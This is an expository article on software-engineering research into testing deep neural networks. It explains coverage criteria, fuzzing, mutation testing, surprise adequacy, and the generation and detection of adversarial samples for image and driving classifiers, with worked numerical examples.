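# Testing deep learning software and detecting adversarial samples: the software engineering research on neural networks

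## What is there to test in a neural network?

Deep learning testing is the branch of software engineering that looks for errors in deep neural networks (DNNs). A DNN is a function built from many layers of simple units, whose numerical weights are learned from data instead of set by a programmer. The field borrows most of its methods from ordinary software testing, including coverage measurement, fuzzing and mutation testing. It also overlaps with security research on adversarial samples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. The field is young. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, traces the field's coverage methods back to 2017.

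Much of this work appears at the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Guo and colleagues count ICSE among the field's four top-tier conferences, and 15 of their 89 papers appeared there, three times as many as at any other conference.

### A small image classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) experimented with a network that labels handwritten digits. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. The network takes each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. It had two inner layers of 100 neurons each and an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit.

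A neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. In the digit network σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Many later networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each neuron in the first inner layer takes in all 784 pixels, each neuron in the second takes in the 100 activations of the first, and each of the ten output neurons takes in the 100 activations of the second. The network is tiny by current standards but has 78,400 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 89,400 weights.

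Finally, a function called softmax converts the ten output scores into ten positive numbers that sum to one. The network labels the input with the digit whose softmax value is largest. Sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes is called classification, and f(x) usually means the label that network f gives to input x.

A training program sets the 89,400 weights, which start out random. It runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, which is high when the correct digit gets a low score. For every weight, the program calculates how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly (these slopes together make up the gradient), and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the training images. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of the test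 images, which they had kept out of training.

### Testing a five-line program

The vocabulary of software testing is easier to learn on an ordinary program. This one, in the language Python, sets a bus fare:

```python
def fare(age):
    cost = 10
    if age < 12:
        cost = 5
    return cost
```

A test suite is the set of inputs used to test a program, for example the ages 8 and 40. A test oracle is whatever decides if the output for each input is correct. In this example, the oracle can be the bus company's price list, under which children under 12 pay 5 and everybody else pays 10. Many programs have no such document. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that the last resort is then a person who judges the output, which is slow and expensive. Crashes don't require this judgment, because a crash is a fault in any program.

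Code coverage measures how much of a program a test suite executes. The Fuzzing Book's *Code Coverage*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines the two most common forms. Statement coverage requires some test to execute each statement, and branch coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false at least once. The single test fare(8) achieves full statement coverage of the code above, but the condition never comes out false, so branch coverage needs a second test such as fare(40). Measuring coverage is useful because tests cannot reveal an error in a line they never run. Full coverage does not guarantee that a suite will find errors, though, since it can run every line without checking any results.

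*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as repeatedly running a program on machine-generated inputs that may be malformed. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces the word "fuzz" to a 1990 study in which Miller and colleagues fed random, invalid input to UNIX utilities. If a fuzzer feeds the text "abc" to fare(), the function crashes because Python cannot compare text with a number. If it feeds in the age −3, the function returns a fare of 5, and the error goes undetected unless the oracle includes a rule on negative ages.

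Random inputs are unlikely to trigger rare behaviour, but code coverage can guide the search. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of university course notes, describes a program that fails only on the input "bad!". If each of the four characters can take 256 values, a random guess has about one chance in four billion of being right. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and changes it further, so it can move from "bood" to "baod" and towards "bad!" one character at a time. It should find the fault within some thousands of attempts.

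Mutation testing checks the test suite instead of the program. The tester makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the suite on these mutants. Suppose a mutant of fare() has <= in place of <. On the ages 8 and 40 it returns the same fares as the original, so it survives, which shows that the suite has no test for a passenger aged exactly 12. Adding that test "kills" the mutant, which returns 5 where the original returns 10. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score. According to The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation Analysis*, a suite that misses artificial faults will probably miss real ones too. Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, if ages are whole numbers, replacing "age < 12" with "age <= 11" produces an equivalent mutant. Lecture notes from George Mason University describe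 such mutants as quite common.

### What changes when the rules come from data

Anybody who reads fare() can find the line that treats children differently, but no line in the digit network tells a 3 from an 8. The network's code is a loop of multiplications and additions that runs the same way for every image, and the joint effect of thousands of weights separates the digits. Code coverage therefore measures almost nothing here. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran single, randomly chosen inputs through a range of networks. In most of them, one input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage, which counts activated neurons instead of executed lines.

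They argued by analogy. A program may contain a fault that appears only if the input equals one particular 32-bit number, and random tests will almost never hit it. Similarly, a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces might go wrong only when "nose" and "red" neurons are both strongly active, as for a picture of a clown, and an ordinary test set may contain no clowns. This analogy assumes that single neurons stand for things like noses, which Szegedy and colleagues had already found reason to doubt. They collected the test images that most strongly activated one neuron and saw that these shared features, such as a round lower stroke. Images chosen in the same way for random combinations of neurons had just as much in common. This suggests that the meaning lies in the pattern of activations across a layer, and that a neuron is a much less natural unit than a branch in a program.

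Deciding whether an output is correct, known as the oracle problem, is harder still. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 still returns a well-formed answer, often with a high score, so someone has to know the right label to notice the error. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) show a photograph of a white shark that a publicly distributed image model labels correctly, but labels "washbasin" when the photograph is flipped left to right. A person sees the mistake at once, but people cannot check millions of generated images, and for some tasks they cannot easily judge the answer by inspecting the input. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a file without running it.

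If fare(12) returns 5, the program has a bug and a programmer can correct the line. The digit network, by contrast, misclassifies about 164 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and its developers expected about that many errors and have no line to correct. They can add or remove training data, change the layers and train again, which may repair some errors and introduce others. Guo and colleagues call a deviation between a model's output and the expected result an "inference error". Inference errors are sensible to count, but the count does not identify their causes.

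### Adversarial samples

If networks only failed on odd pictures like the clown, better data might be a sufficient answer. Szegedy and colleagues found that they also fail right next to inputs they classify correctly. Write c(x) for the true label of an input x. An adversarial sample is an input x + d, where d is a small change and

f(x + d) ≠ c(x).

The change has to be carefully chosen. On the digit network described above, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Changes computed for the network averaged only 0.058 but caused errors on every training image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that fits the formula for a neuron. A neuron sums over all its inputs, so hundreds of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large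 one if they all push the sum the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures commonly used to say how small a change to an image is. L₀ counts the pixels that differ, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. None of them matches human perception exactly, and a network may resist changes that are small under one measure but fail on changes that are small under another.

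Three attacks recur throughout the literature as benchmarks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the quick and cheap baseline.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest that uses gradients alone.
- The Carlini-Wagner attacks (C&W) are slower and look for the smallest change that works, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats them as a stronger benchmark than FGSM.

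Researchers usually report results against a benchmark attack as the network's accuracy. Mądry's group trained an MNIST network that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, while their network for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, kept 46%. All three attacks assume that the attacker has the network's weights, but an attacker without them can often use adversarial samples made for another network. Samples that Szegedy and colleagues made for a network with 200 neurons per inner layer also fooled the 100-neuron network 20.3% of the time. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the problem persists.

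The formula above does not specify whether the network must label the original x correctly. Szegedy's group required it to. Without that condition, any image the network already mislabels satisfies the formula with d = 0. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases.

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018; presented at ICSE 2019) drops both the condition and the requirement of a small change. It calls x adversarial whenever f(x) ≠ c(x), and explicitly includes ordinary test images that the network mislabels. The paper's CIFAR10 network has a test accuracy of 90.5%, so by this definition nearly one test image in ten is adversarial without any attack.

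A detector's reported results depend on whether "adversarial" includes ordinary images that the network misclassifies. To detect adversarial samples, Wang's group measured how often slightly altered copies of a network give an input a different label from the original's. In one MNIST setting, the average was 3.9% for normal images, 32.5% for misclassified images, 54.5% for FGSM samples and 27.7% for C&W samples. A detector that relies on this signal will therefore look better or worse depending on the mixture of inputs. No fixed correction works, because the order of misclassified images and FGSM samples can reverse. In one CIFAR10 setting, misclassified images averaged 32.2% and FGSM samples 27.9%. Wang's group lists every category separately, but when a paper gives only one pooled figure for "adversarial" inputs, that figure is not comparable with one from a paper that uses the narrow definition.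 Tonella (2022), in a keynote on misconceptions in deep learning testing, made the same point about other basic terms in the field, such as "bug" and "valid input".

### Before release and in use

Researchers put these ideas to two uses that require different evidence. The first is testing before release, to find failures while developers can still act on them. The tester chooses the inputs, can spend hours on them, and can pay people to label the interesting ones. A good result is a varied set of real failures, which developers can use to retrain the model or justify withholding it.

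Detection in use applies to a model that is already running. Inputs arrive without labels, and the detector must determine, usually in a fraction of a second, whether the model's answer is safe to accept. The system can then reject a suspicious input or pass it to a person. False alarms matter far more here than in testing. Suppose one input in a thousand is bad and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Even if it catches every bad input, it will raise about fifty false alarms for each one. Ahuja and colleagues describe a related kind of monitoring for changes that need not involve an attacker. It compares the data a deployed model receives with its training data, so that developers can retrain the model when the two diverge.

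Research on testing and research on detection often use the same adversarial samples. *RobOT* (2021), a paper on generating tests, notes that several testing papers use FGSM, PGD and C&W to produce test cases, and Wang's group used FGSM and C&W samples to evaluate a detector. The samples are stronger evidence of a network's failures than of a detector's reliability. Any FGSM sample that fools a network is a real failure of that network, no matter who made it. But a detector that catches FGSM samples has passed a test against only one known method, and a real attacker can use another.

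## How do coverage criteria turn activations into a score?

A coverage criterion for a network consists of a list of targets and a rule for deciding whether a test input reaches one. The score is usually the share of targets that the whole test suite reaches. In ordinary code, the targets can be lines or branches, but a network's activations are continuous numbers, so researchers have to decide what counts as a target. Guo and colleagues list more than forty criteria just for feedforward networks, in which data flows one way from input to output.

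A small example shows how the main criteria differ. One layer has four neurons, n₁ to n₄, and the test suite has two inputs, A and B, which produce these activations:

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues define neuron coverage (NC) as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. If N is the set of neurons and T the test suite,

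NC = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

At a threshold of 0.5, input A activates n₁ and n₄, and input B activates n₁ and n₃. Three of the four neurons have been active at least once, so neuron coverage is 75%. At a threshold of 0.2, n₂ also counts because it reaches 0.3 on input A, and coverage is 100%. At 0.8, only n₁ counts and coverage is 25%. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs where the paper's text means "for at least one". Read literally, it would give 25% at a threshold of 0.5, since only n₁ is active on both inputs.)

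Coverage also depends on how activations are scaled. Some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so Pei and colleagues rescaled the activations within such a layer for each input, turning the lowest into 0 and the highest into 1. The most active neuron in the layer then passes any threshold below 1. At a threshold of 0.95, coverage in the example is 0% without rescaling and 50% with it, because n₁ becomes 1 on input A and n₃ becomes 1 on input B. Two neuron coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold and scaling rule.

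Pei and colleagues meant neuron coverage to estimate how many of a network's learned rules a test suite exercises. To support this, they compared pairs of images on LeNet-5, a digit network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. This shows that the set of active neurons depends on what is in the image, but it doesn't show that each neuron represents a separate rule.

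Neuron coverage also doesn't require a test suite to include its own motivating example, the clown picture. A suite with one ordinary face and one red car, but no clown, would activate the "nose" and "red" neurons separately, and neuron coverage would count both as covered.

A low threshold makes the criterion easy to satisfy. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) count a neuron as active whenever its weighted sum is not negative, and observe that a few training images can then bring neuron coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks.

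### Dividing up each neuron's range

Neuron coverage treats an activation of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five criteria that retain more detail. For three of them, the tester first runs every training input through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Ma and colleagues call the interval between these two values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. They reasoned that training largely determines how a neuron behaves, so ordinary inputs should produce activations inside the interval. Faults may lie in either region, so a test suite should cover both.

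k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test suite reaches:

KMNC = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

Suppose each of the four neurons in the example had a training range of 0 to 1, divided into k = 5 sections of width 0.2. The two activations of n₁, 0.9 and 0.7, fall in different sections, and the same is true for each of the other three neurons. The suite therefore reaches 8 of 20 sections, or 40%. No suite of two inputs could reach more, because each input reaches at most one section per neuron.

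A large k therefore requires a large test suite. Ma and colleagues used values of 1,000 and 10,000. On LeNet-4, a digit-recognition network with 148 neurons, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 70.4% of the sections at k = 1,000 and 39.7% at k = 10,000. Full coverage at k = 10,000 would require each neuron's activation to fall in a different section for every image.

Neuron boundary coverage counts the corner-case regions that the tests reach. Each neuron has two, one below the range of its outputs on the training data and one above, so the score is the number reached divided by twice the number of neurons. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and divides by the number of neurons. Ma and colleagues singled out the upper regions because earlier work on interpreting networks suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful patterns.

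An activation outside the range seen in training can raise one coverage score while contributing nothing to another. If every neuron's training range is 0 to 1, inputs A and B reach no corner-case region, so boundary coverage and strong activation coverage are both 0%. Suppose instead that no training input pushed n₃ above 0.6. Input B's activation of 0.75 would then fall in n₃'s upper corner-case region, raising boundary coverage to 1/8 and strong activation coverage to 1/4. Five-section coverage would fall to 7/20, because 0.75 would no longer lie in any section of n₃.

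Guo and colleagues classify the two corner-case criteria as free of hyperparameters (settings that the tester must choose). That holds if the tester uses the exact training extremes as bounds, but moving the bounds changes the results sharply. On LeNet-4, the MNIST test images reached 9.1% of the corner-case regions, but only 0.7% after Ma and colleagues moved each bound outwards by half of the neuron's standard deviation.

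Ma and colleagues also added 10,000 adversarial samples to the 10,000 test images and measured coverage again. With samples from JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels, strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 rose from 13.5% to 27.7%. They took increases like this as a sign that raising coverage could expose more defects. However, some of the increase may come from doubling the number of images.

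### Ranking and combining the neurons in a layer

The other two *DeepGauge* criteria compare neurons within the same layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. For k = 1, the most active neurons are n₁ on input A and n₃ on input B, so coverage is 2/4. For k = 2, input A adds n₄, so coverage is 3/4. This criterion needs no training data or threshold, and rescaling a layer does not affect it because the order of the neurons stays the same.

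A top-k neuron pattern is the combination of the k most active neurons in every layer for a given input. The score is the number of different patterns, not a percentage. A and B produce two patterns. On the 52-neuron digit network LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues found only 76 top-1 patterns in the 10,000 MNIST test images. But on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two photograph classifiers with about 16,000 and 94,000 neurons, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, so on networks of that size the score is little more than a count of the inputs.

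DeepCT, a criterion that Guo and colleagues also describe, borrows from combinatorial testing, which aims to try every combination of a few settings. It marks each neuron as on or off and checks which combinations within a layer have occurred. The example has six pairs of neurons, and each pair can be in four states, which makes 24 targets. At a threshold of 0.5, A and B reach 11 of them. Unlike neuron coverage, DeepCT has a separate target for "nose" and "red" being active together, if they are in the same layer. The drawback is the number of targets, since a layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 pairwise targets and about 1.3 million three-way ones.

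### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

Sun and colleagues based their criteria on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which comes from safety-critical software. NASA developed MC/DC, and guidance on aircraft software uses it for the most critical programs. When a decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can independently change the outcome.

Suppose that a bus company charges half fare if the passenger is a child or a student, and only off-peak. These four tests, which follow the pattern of an example by Sun and colleagues, achieve full MC/DC:

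| Test | Child | Student | Off-peak | Half fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Across tests 1 and 2, every condition and the decision are each true once and false once, but these tests do not show which condition changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether the passenger is a child, so they show that this condition affects the decision. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for whether the passenger is a student, and tests 1 and 4 for the time of day.

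In a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron in one layer as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. The targets are pairs of neurons, one from each layer, and it takes two inputs to cover a pair. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, and negative if the sum is below zero, where ReLU switches the neuron off. The four criteria differ in what must change between the two inputs:

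| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value, keeps sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps sign |
| Value-value | changes value, keeps sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps sign |

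The tester must define what counts as a change in value. Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They admit that these choices were experimental. Their definitions also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.

Suppose the example also has a neuron n₅ in the next layer that computes n₄ − n₃. Its sum is 0.6 on input A and −0.45 on input B, so its sign changes, while all four earlier neurons stay positive. If a change in value means a difference of at least 0.5, then A and B cover the pair (n₃, n₅) for value-sign coverage, since n₃ changes by 0.65, but not (n₄, n₅), since n₄ changes by only 0.4. Sign-sign coverage requires an input that switches off one of these earlier neurons. A third input with activations (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0), where the sum behind n₄ is negative, would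 bring the sum of n₅ to −0.1. Together with A, it covers (n₄, n₅) for sign-sign coverage.

These conditions only approximate the independent effect that MC/DC requires, because the other neurons may change their values as long as they keep their signs. In one of the paper's worked examples, the first of three neurons switches off, a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14, and the pair counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2 and is multiplied by a weight of −7. If only the first neuron had changed, the neuron in the next layer would have fallen to 0, which the paper's definition counts as positive, so its sign would not have changed.

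Sun and colleagues intended their criteria to fall between neuron coverage and an earlier criterion called safety coverage, which requires a test of every possible pattern of signs. A network with 200 ReLU neurons could have up to 2²⁰⁰ such patterns. They prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage when a neuron counts as active if its sign is positive, because covering a pair requires the decision neuron to be positive on one of the two inputs. Sign-sign coverage was demanding but feasible on ten small MNIST networks, where the generated tests covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial sample.

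### Measuring surprise

Criteria that count neurons or sections reveal little about a single input. For example, A and B each score 4/20 alone in five-section coverage, as would any other input whose activations lie in the training range. Kim, Feldt and Yoo made this objection in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018, presented at ICSE 2019) and proposed giving every input its own score. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations lie from those the network produced on its training data. An input's activation trace is the list of its activations, which for A is (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7).

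Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how common a trace like this was in training. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump K on every training trace and averages their heights at the new trace. If a(x) is the trace of x and the training set has m inputs x₁ to xₘ,

density(x) = (1/m) × [K(a(x) − a(x₁)) + … + K(a(x) − a(xₘ))]

LSA(x) = −log density(x).

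The density is high where training traces are close together, and the minus sign means that a low density gives a high LSA. If the density at a trace is ten times lower, its LSA is about 2.3 higher. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compared an input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, because an image can be ordinary among all the training images but unusual among those classified as a 3.

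Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides one distance by another. Suppose that the network gives A and B the same label. The training data contains one trace with that label, S = (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and one with a different label, D = (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the nearest training trace with the same label as the new input. Here that is S, at a distance of 0.3 from A and about 0.72 from B.
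2. Starting from S, and not from the new input, find the nearest trace with a different label. This is D, at a distance of 0.6.
3. Divide the first distance by the second. DSA is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for A and 0.72/0.6 ≈ 1.2 for B.

Input B is the more surprising of the two. The second distance measures the gap between classes, so the method suits only classifiers. A network that outputs a steering angle has no class boundaries, so Kim and colleagues used only the likelihood form for such models.

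Surprise coverage combines these individual scores into one for the whole suite. The tester picks an upper bound, divides the range from 0 to that bound into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one input. With an upper bound of 2 and four buckets, A falls in the first bucket and B in the third, so coverage is 50%. With the 1,000 buckets that Kim and colleagues used, the same two inputs would cover 0.2%.

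Kim and colleagues used buckets because they wanted a test suite to range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones. They set an upper bound because surprise has no natural maximum and extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant. A photograph of a traffic sign, for example, is not a useful test of an animal classifier. But the tester chooses the bound. For likelihood-based coverage, Kim and colleagues chose 2,000 for their MNIST network, 100 for CIFAR10, and 150 and 5 for two driving models, so 60% coverage on one of these networks is not comparable with 60% on another.

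Kim and colleagues then added 5,000 adversarial samples, made with five attack methods, to the MNIST test images. Distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3% and strong activation coverage from 10.9% to 57.3%, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. The newer criteria respond to differences that neuron coverage misses at this threshold, but these results don't show whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults.

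Surprise also depends on which layer the tester takes the trace from. One experiment used LSA to separate C&W samples from normal MNIST images and measured the result by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random adversarial sample scores higher than a random normal image. Guessing gives 50%. Three earlier layers gave results above 99%, but the last hidden layer gave 38%, because the C&W samples tended to be less surprising than the normal images there. Results also vary when the network is retrained. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same MNIST network 100 times, and the ROC-AUC of LSA on FGSM samples ranged from 88.2% to 96.3%.

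### Paths, causal links and input distributions

Later criteria are meant to capture how a network reaches its answer. Guo and colleagues describe DeepPath, which records the combinations of on/off states that occur along sequences of connected neurons across layers. In the example, the path from n₃ to n₅ has four possible combinations. At a threshold of 0.5, input A produces off-on and input B produces on-off, so the suite covers two of the four.

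Most neurons on an arbitrary path may have little influence on the result, so *NPC* (Neuron Path Coverage, 2022) uses only the critical ones. It finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. The critical neurons in successive layers form a decision path, and inputs with similar paths presumably share the same decision logic. One version of NPC measures which paths the tests exercise, and the other measures how thoroughly they vary the activations along each path. NPC comes closer to the idea of a program path than neuron coverage does, but it depends on relevance propagation to identify the right neurons.

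Causal coverage, which Guo and colleagues attribute to Ji and others, uses the network's activations to infer which neurons influence which others and represents these influences as a graph. It then compares the graph inferred from the test suite with a reference graph and checks which of the supposed links between neurons the tests can disprove.

Input distribution coverage does not use the network's neurons. The tester trains a second model, a variational autoencoder, to compress each input into a short list of numbers that describe its main features. The tester then divides the range of each number into sections and measures how many combinations of sections the test suite reaches, much as DeepCT does with neurons. Before measuring, a filter removes inputs that do not resemble the training data, so that random noise cannot raise the score. The method is one of the few options when the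 tested model is accessible only through a remote service, but its targets are only as meaningful as the features the autoencoder has learned.

### What the criteria need and what they cost

Guo and colleagues sort the criteria for feedforward networks by the part of the network they measure. Paths account for 35.4% of the criteria, single neurons for 33.3%, layers for 27.1% and connections for 4.2%. The boundaries between these groups are loose. For example, Guo and colleagues count surprise coverage as a path criterion because a trace can span several layers, but Kim and colleagues computed the likelihood form from one layer at a time because using every neuron was computationally infeasible.

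The survey also sorts criteria by the access they require. Nearly three quarters need the activations but not the weights, 13.9% need full access, and 12.7% need only inputs and outputs. For testers, the more practical differences are the number of targets and the choices they have to make:

| Criterion | Number of targets | Uses training data | Tester chooses | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
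| Neuron coverage | one per neuron | no | threshold, scaling | 75% (threshold 0.5) |
| k-multisection | k per neuron | yes | k | 40% (k = 5) |
| Boundary | two per neuron | yes | any margin beyond the training range | 0% (range 0 to 1) |
| Top-k | one per neuron | no | k | 50% (k = 1) |
| Value-sign | one per pair of neurons in adjacent layers | no | what counts as a change in value | 25% (four pairs with n₅) |
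| Distance-based surprise coverage | one per bucket | yes | layer, buckets, upper bound | 50% (four buckets up to 2) |

Neuron coverage needs the least computation: one run of the network per test input and one yes-or-no record per neuron. The criteria in *DeepGauge* that use training ranges add a single pass over the training data, which is more than 1.4 million images for a photograph classifier such as ResNet-50. At k = 10,000, that network has about 940 million sections to track. Criteria that use pairs of neurons can also have many items to track, since a network with two inner layers of 100 neurons each has 10,000 pairs between those layers alone.

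Surprise adequacy takes a lot of computation because each test input has to be compared with the stored training traces. Running DSA on MNIST means comparing 10,000 test images with 60,000 training images, which can require up to 600 million distances. The original program took 4 minutes and 44 seconds on a laptop. Weiss and colleagues rewrote it to do the same calculation in 13 seconds. They also found that using a random third of the training data reduced DSA's ability to detect adversarial samples by less than 1%. Even with both changes, the amount of computation still grows with the size of the training set multiplied by the size of the test suite.

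The thresholds, sections and buckets in these criteria are arbitrary, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out an advantage of such fixed targets: adding inputs can never lower the score, because a target stays covered once any input has reached it. Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 criterion that uses the continuous activations directly, avoids the arbitrary cut-offs, but its score can fall when inputs are added.

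## How are test inputs generated and judged?

A tester can easily produce a million new inputs for a network, for example by adding fog to photographs. Nobody has labelled these inputs, so the tester needs another way to tell when an answer is wrong. Most tools use differential testing or metamorphic testing, which software engineers already used on ordinary programs that lacked a test oracle.

### Substitutes for a label

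Differential testing runs several programs built for the same task on the same input and compares their answers. If one driving model steers left where two others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this a pseudo-oracle because it stands in for a missing reference answer. The comparison does not show which model erred, and it misses any mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. However, adversarial samples made for one network can also fool another, which gives some reason to doubt this.

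Metamorphic testing needs only one model. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the correct answer, and checks whether the model's answer shows that effect. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 still knows that sin(−1.3) must equal −sin(1.3), so a program that breaks this rule, called a metamorphic relation, has a fault. For a driving model, one such relation is that rain should barely change the steering angle.

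"About the same" requires a tolerance, because a car can safely take slightly different angles on the same road. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, accept a model's answer on a changed image if

(human's angle − model's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE.

The human's angle is the steering angle the driver chose when the camera took the original image. MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester picks. Angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees.

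Suppose the driver steered at 5 degrees (0.2), and the model steers at 15 degrees (0.6) once rain is added. The squared difference is 0.16. Tian and colleagues give an MSE of 0.06 for the Chauffeur model, so the test reports an error if λ is 2 (a limit of 0.12) but not if λ is 3 (a limit of 0.18). At λ = 5, the value behind the paper's main results, the model can differ from the driver by nearly 14 degrees (0.55) before the test reports an error.

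This rule still needs labels for the original images, but not for the new ones. A stricter metamorphic test would compare the model's outputs for the original and new images. The rule also allows larger deviations for less accurate models, because their MSE is higher, so error counts for different models are hard to compare.

### DeepXplore searches for disagreement

Pei and colleagues built differential testing into DeepXplore, the tool for which they invented neuron coverage. It starts from a seed, an existing input that all the models put in the same class c, and alters it until one of them disagrees. The tool picks one model j at random, along with a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and tries to increase

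objective(x) = (sum of Fₖ(x) over all models k except j) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x).

Here Fₖ(x) is model k's score for class c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The objective increases when the other models' scores for class c rise, when model j's score for c falls, or when neuron n becomes more active. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of these three terms.

For example, suppose two models sort pictures into cars and faces, and they give a picture of a red car scores of 0.95 and 0.90 for "car". Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.05 if λ₁ is 1 and the second model is j. Altering the picture so that the scores fall to 0.85 and 0.30 raises the objective to 0.55, and the second model now classifies the picture as a face.

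DeepXplore finds such pictures in four steps:

1. It calculates the gradient of the objective with respect to the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed.
2. It restricts the gradient so that the change stays realistic. To imitate lighting, all pixels must change by the same amount. To imitate dirt on a lens, only small patches may get darker.
3. It moves the input a short way in the resulting direction and runs all the models on it.
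4. If model j now disagrees with the others, it saves the input and records which neurons were active. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

Inputs other than images need their own restrictions. DeepXplore may add entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, but may not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

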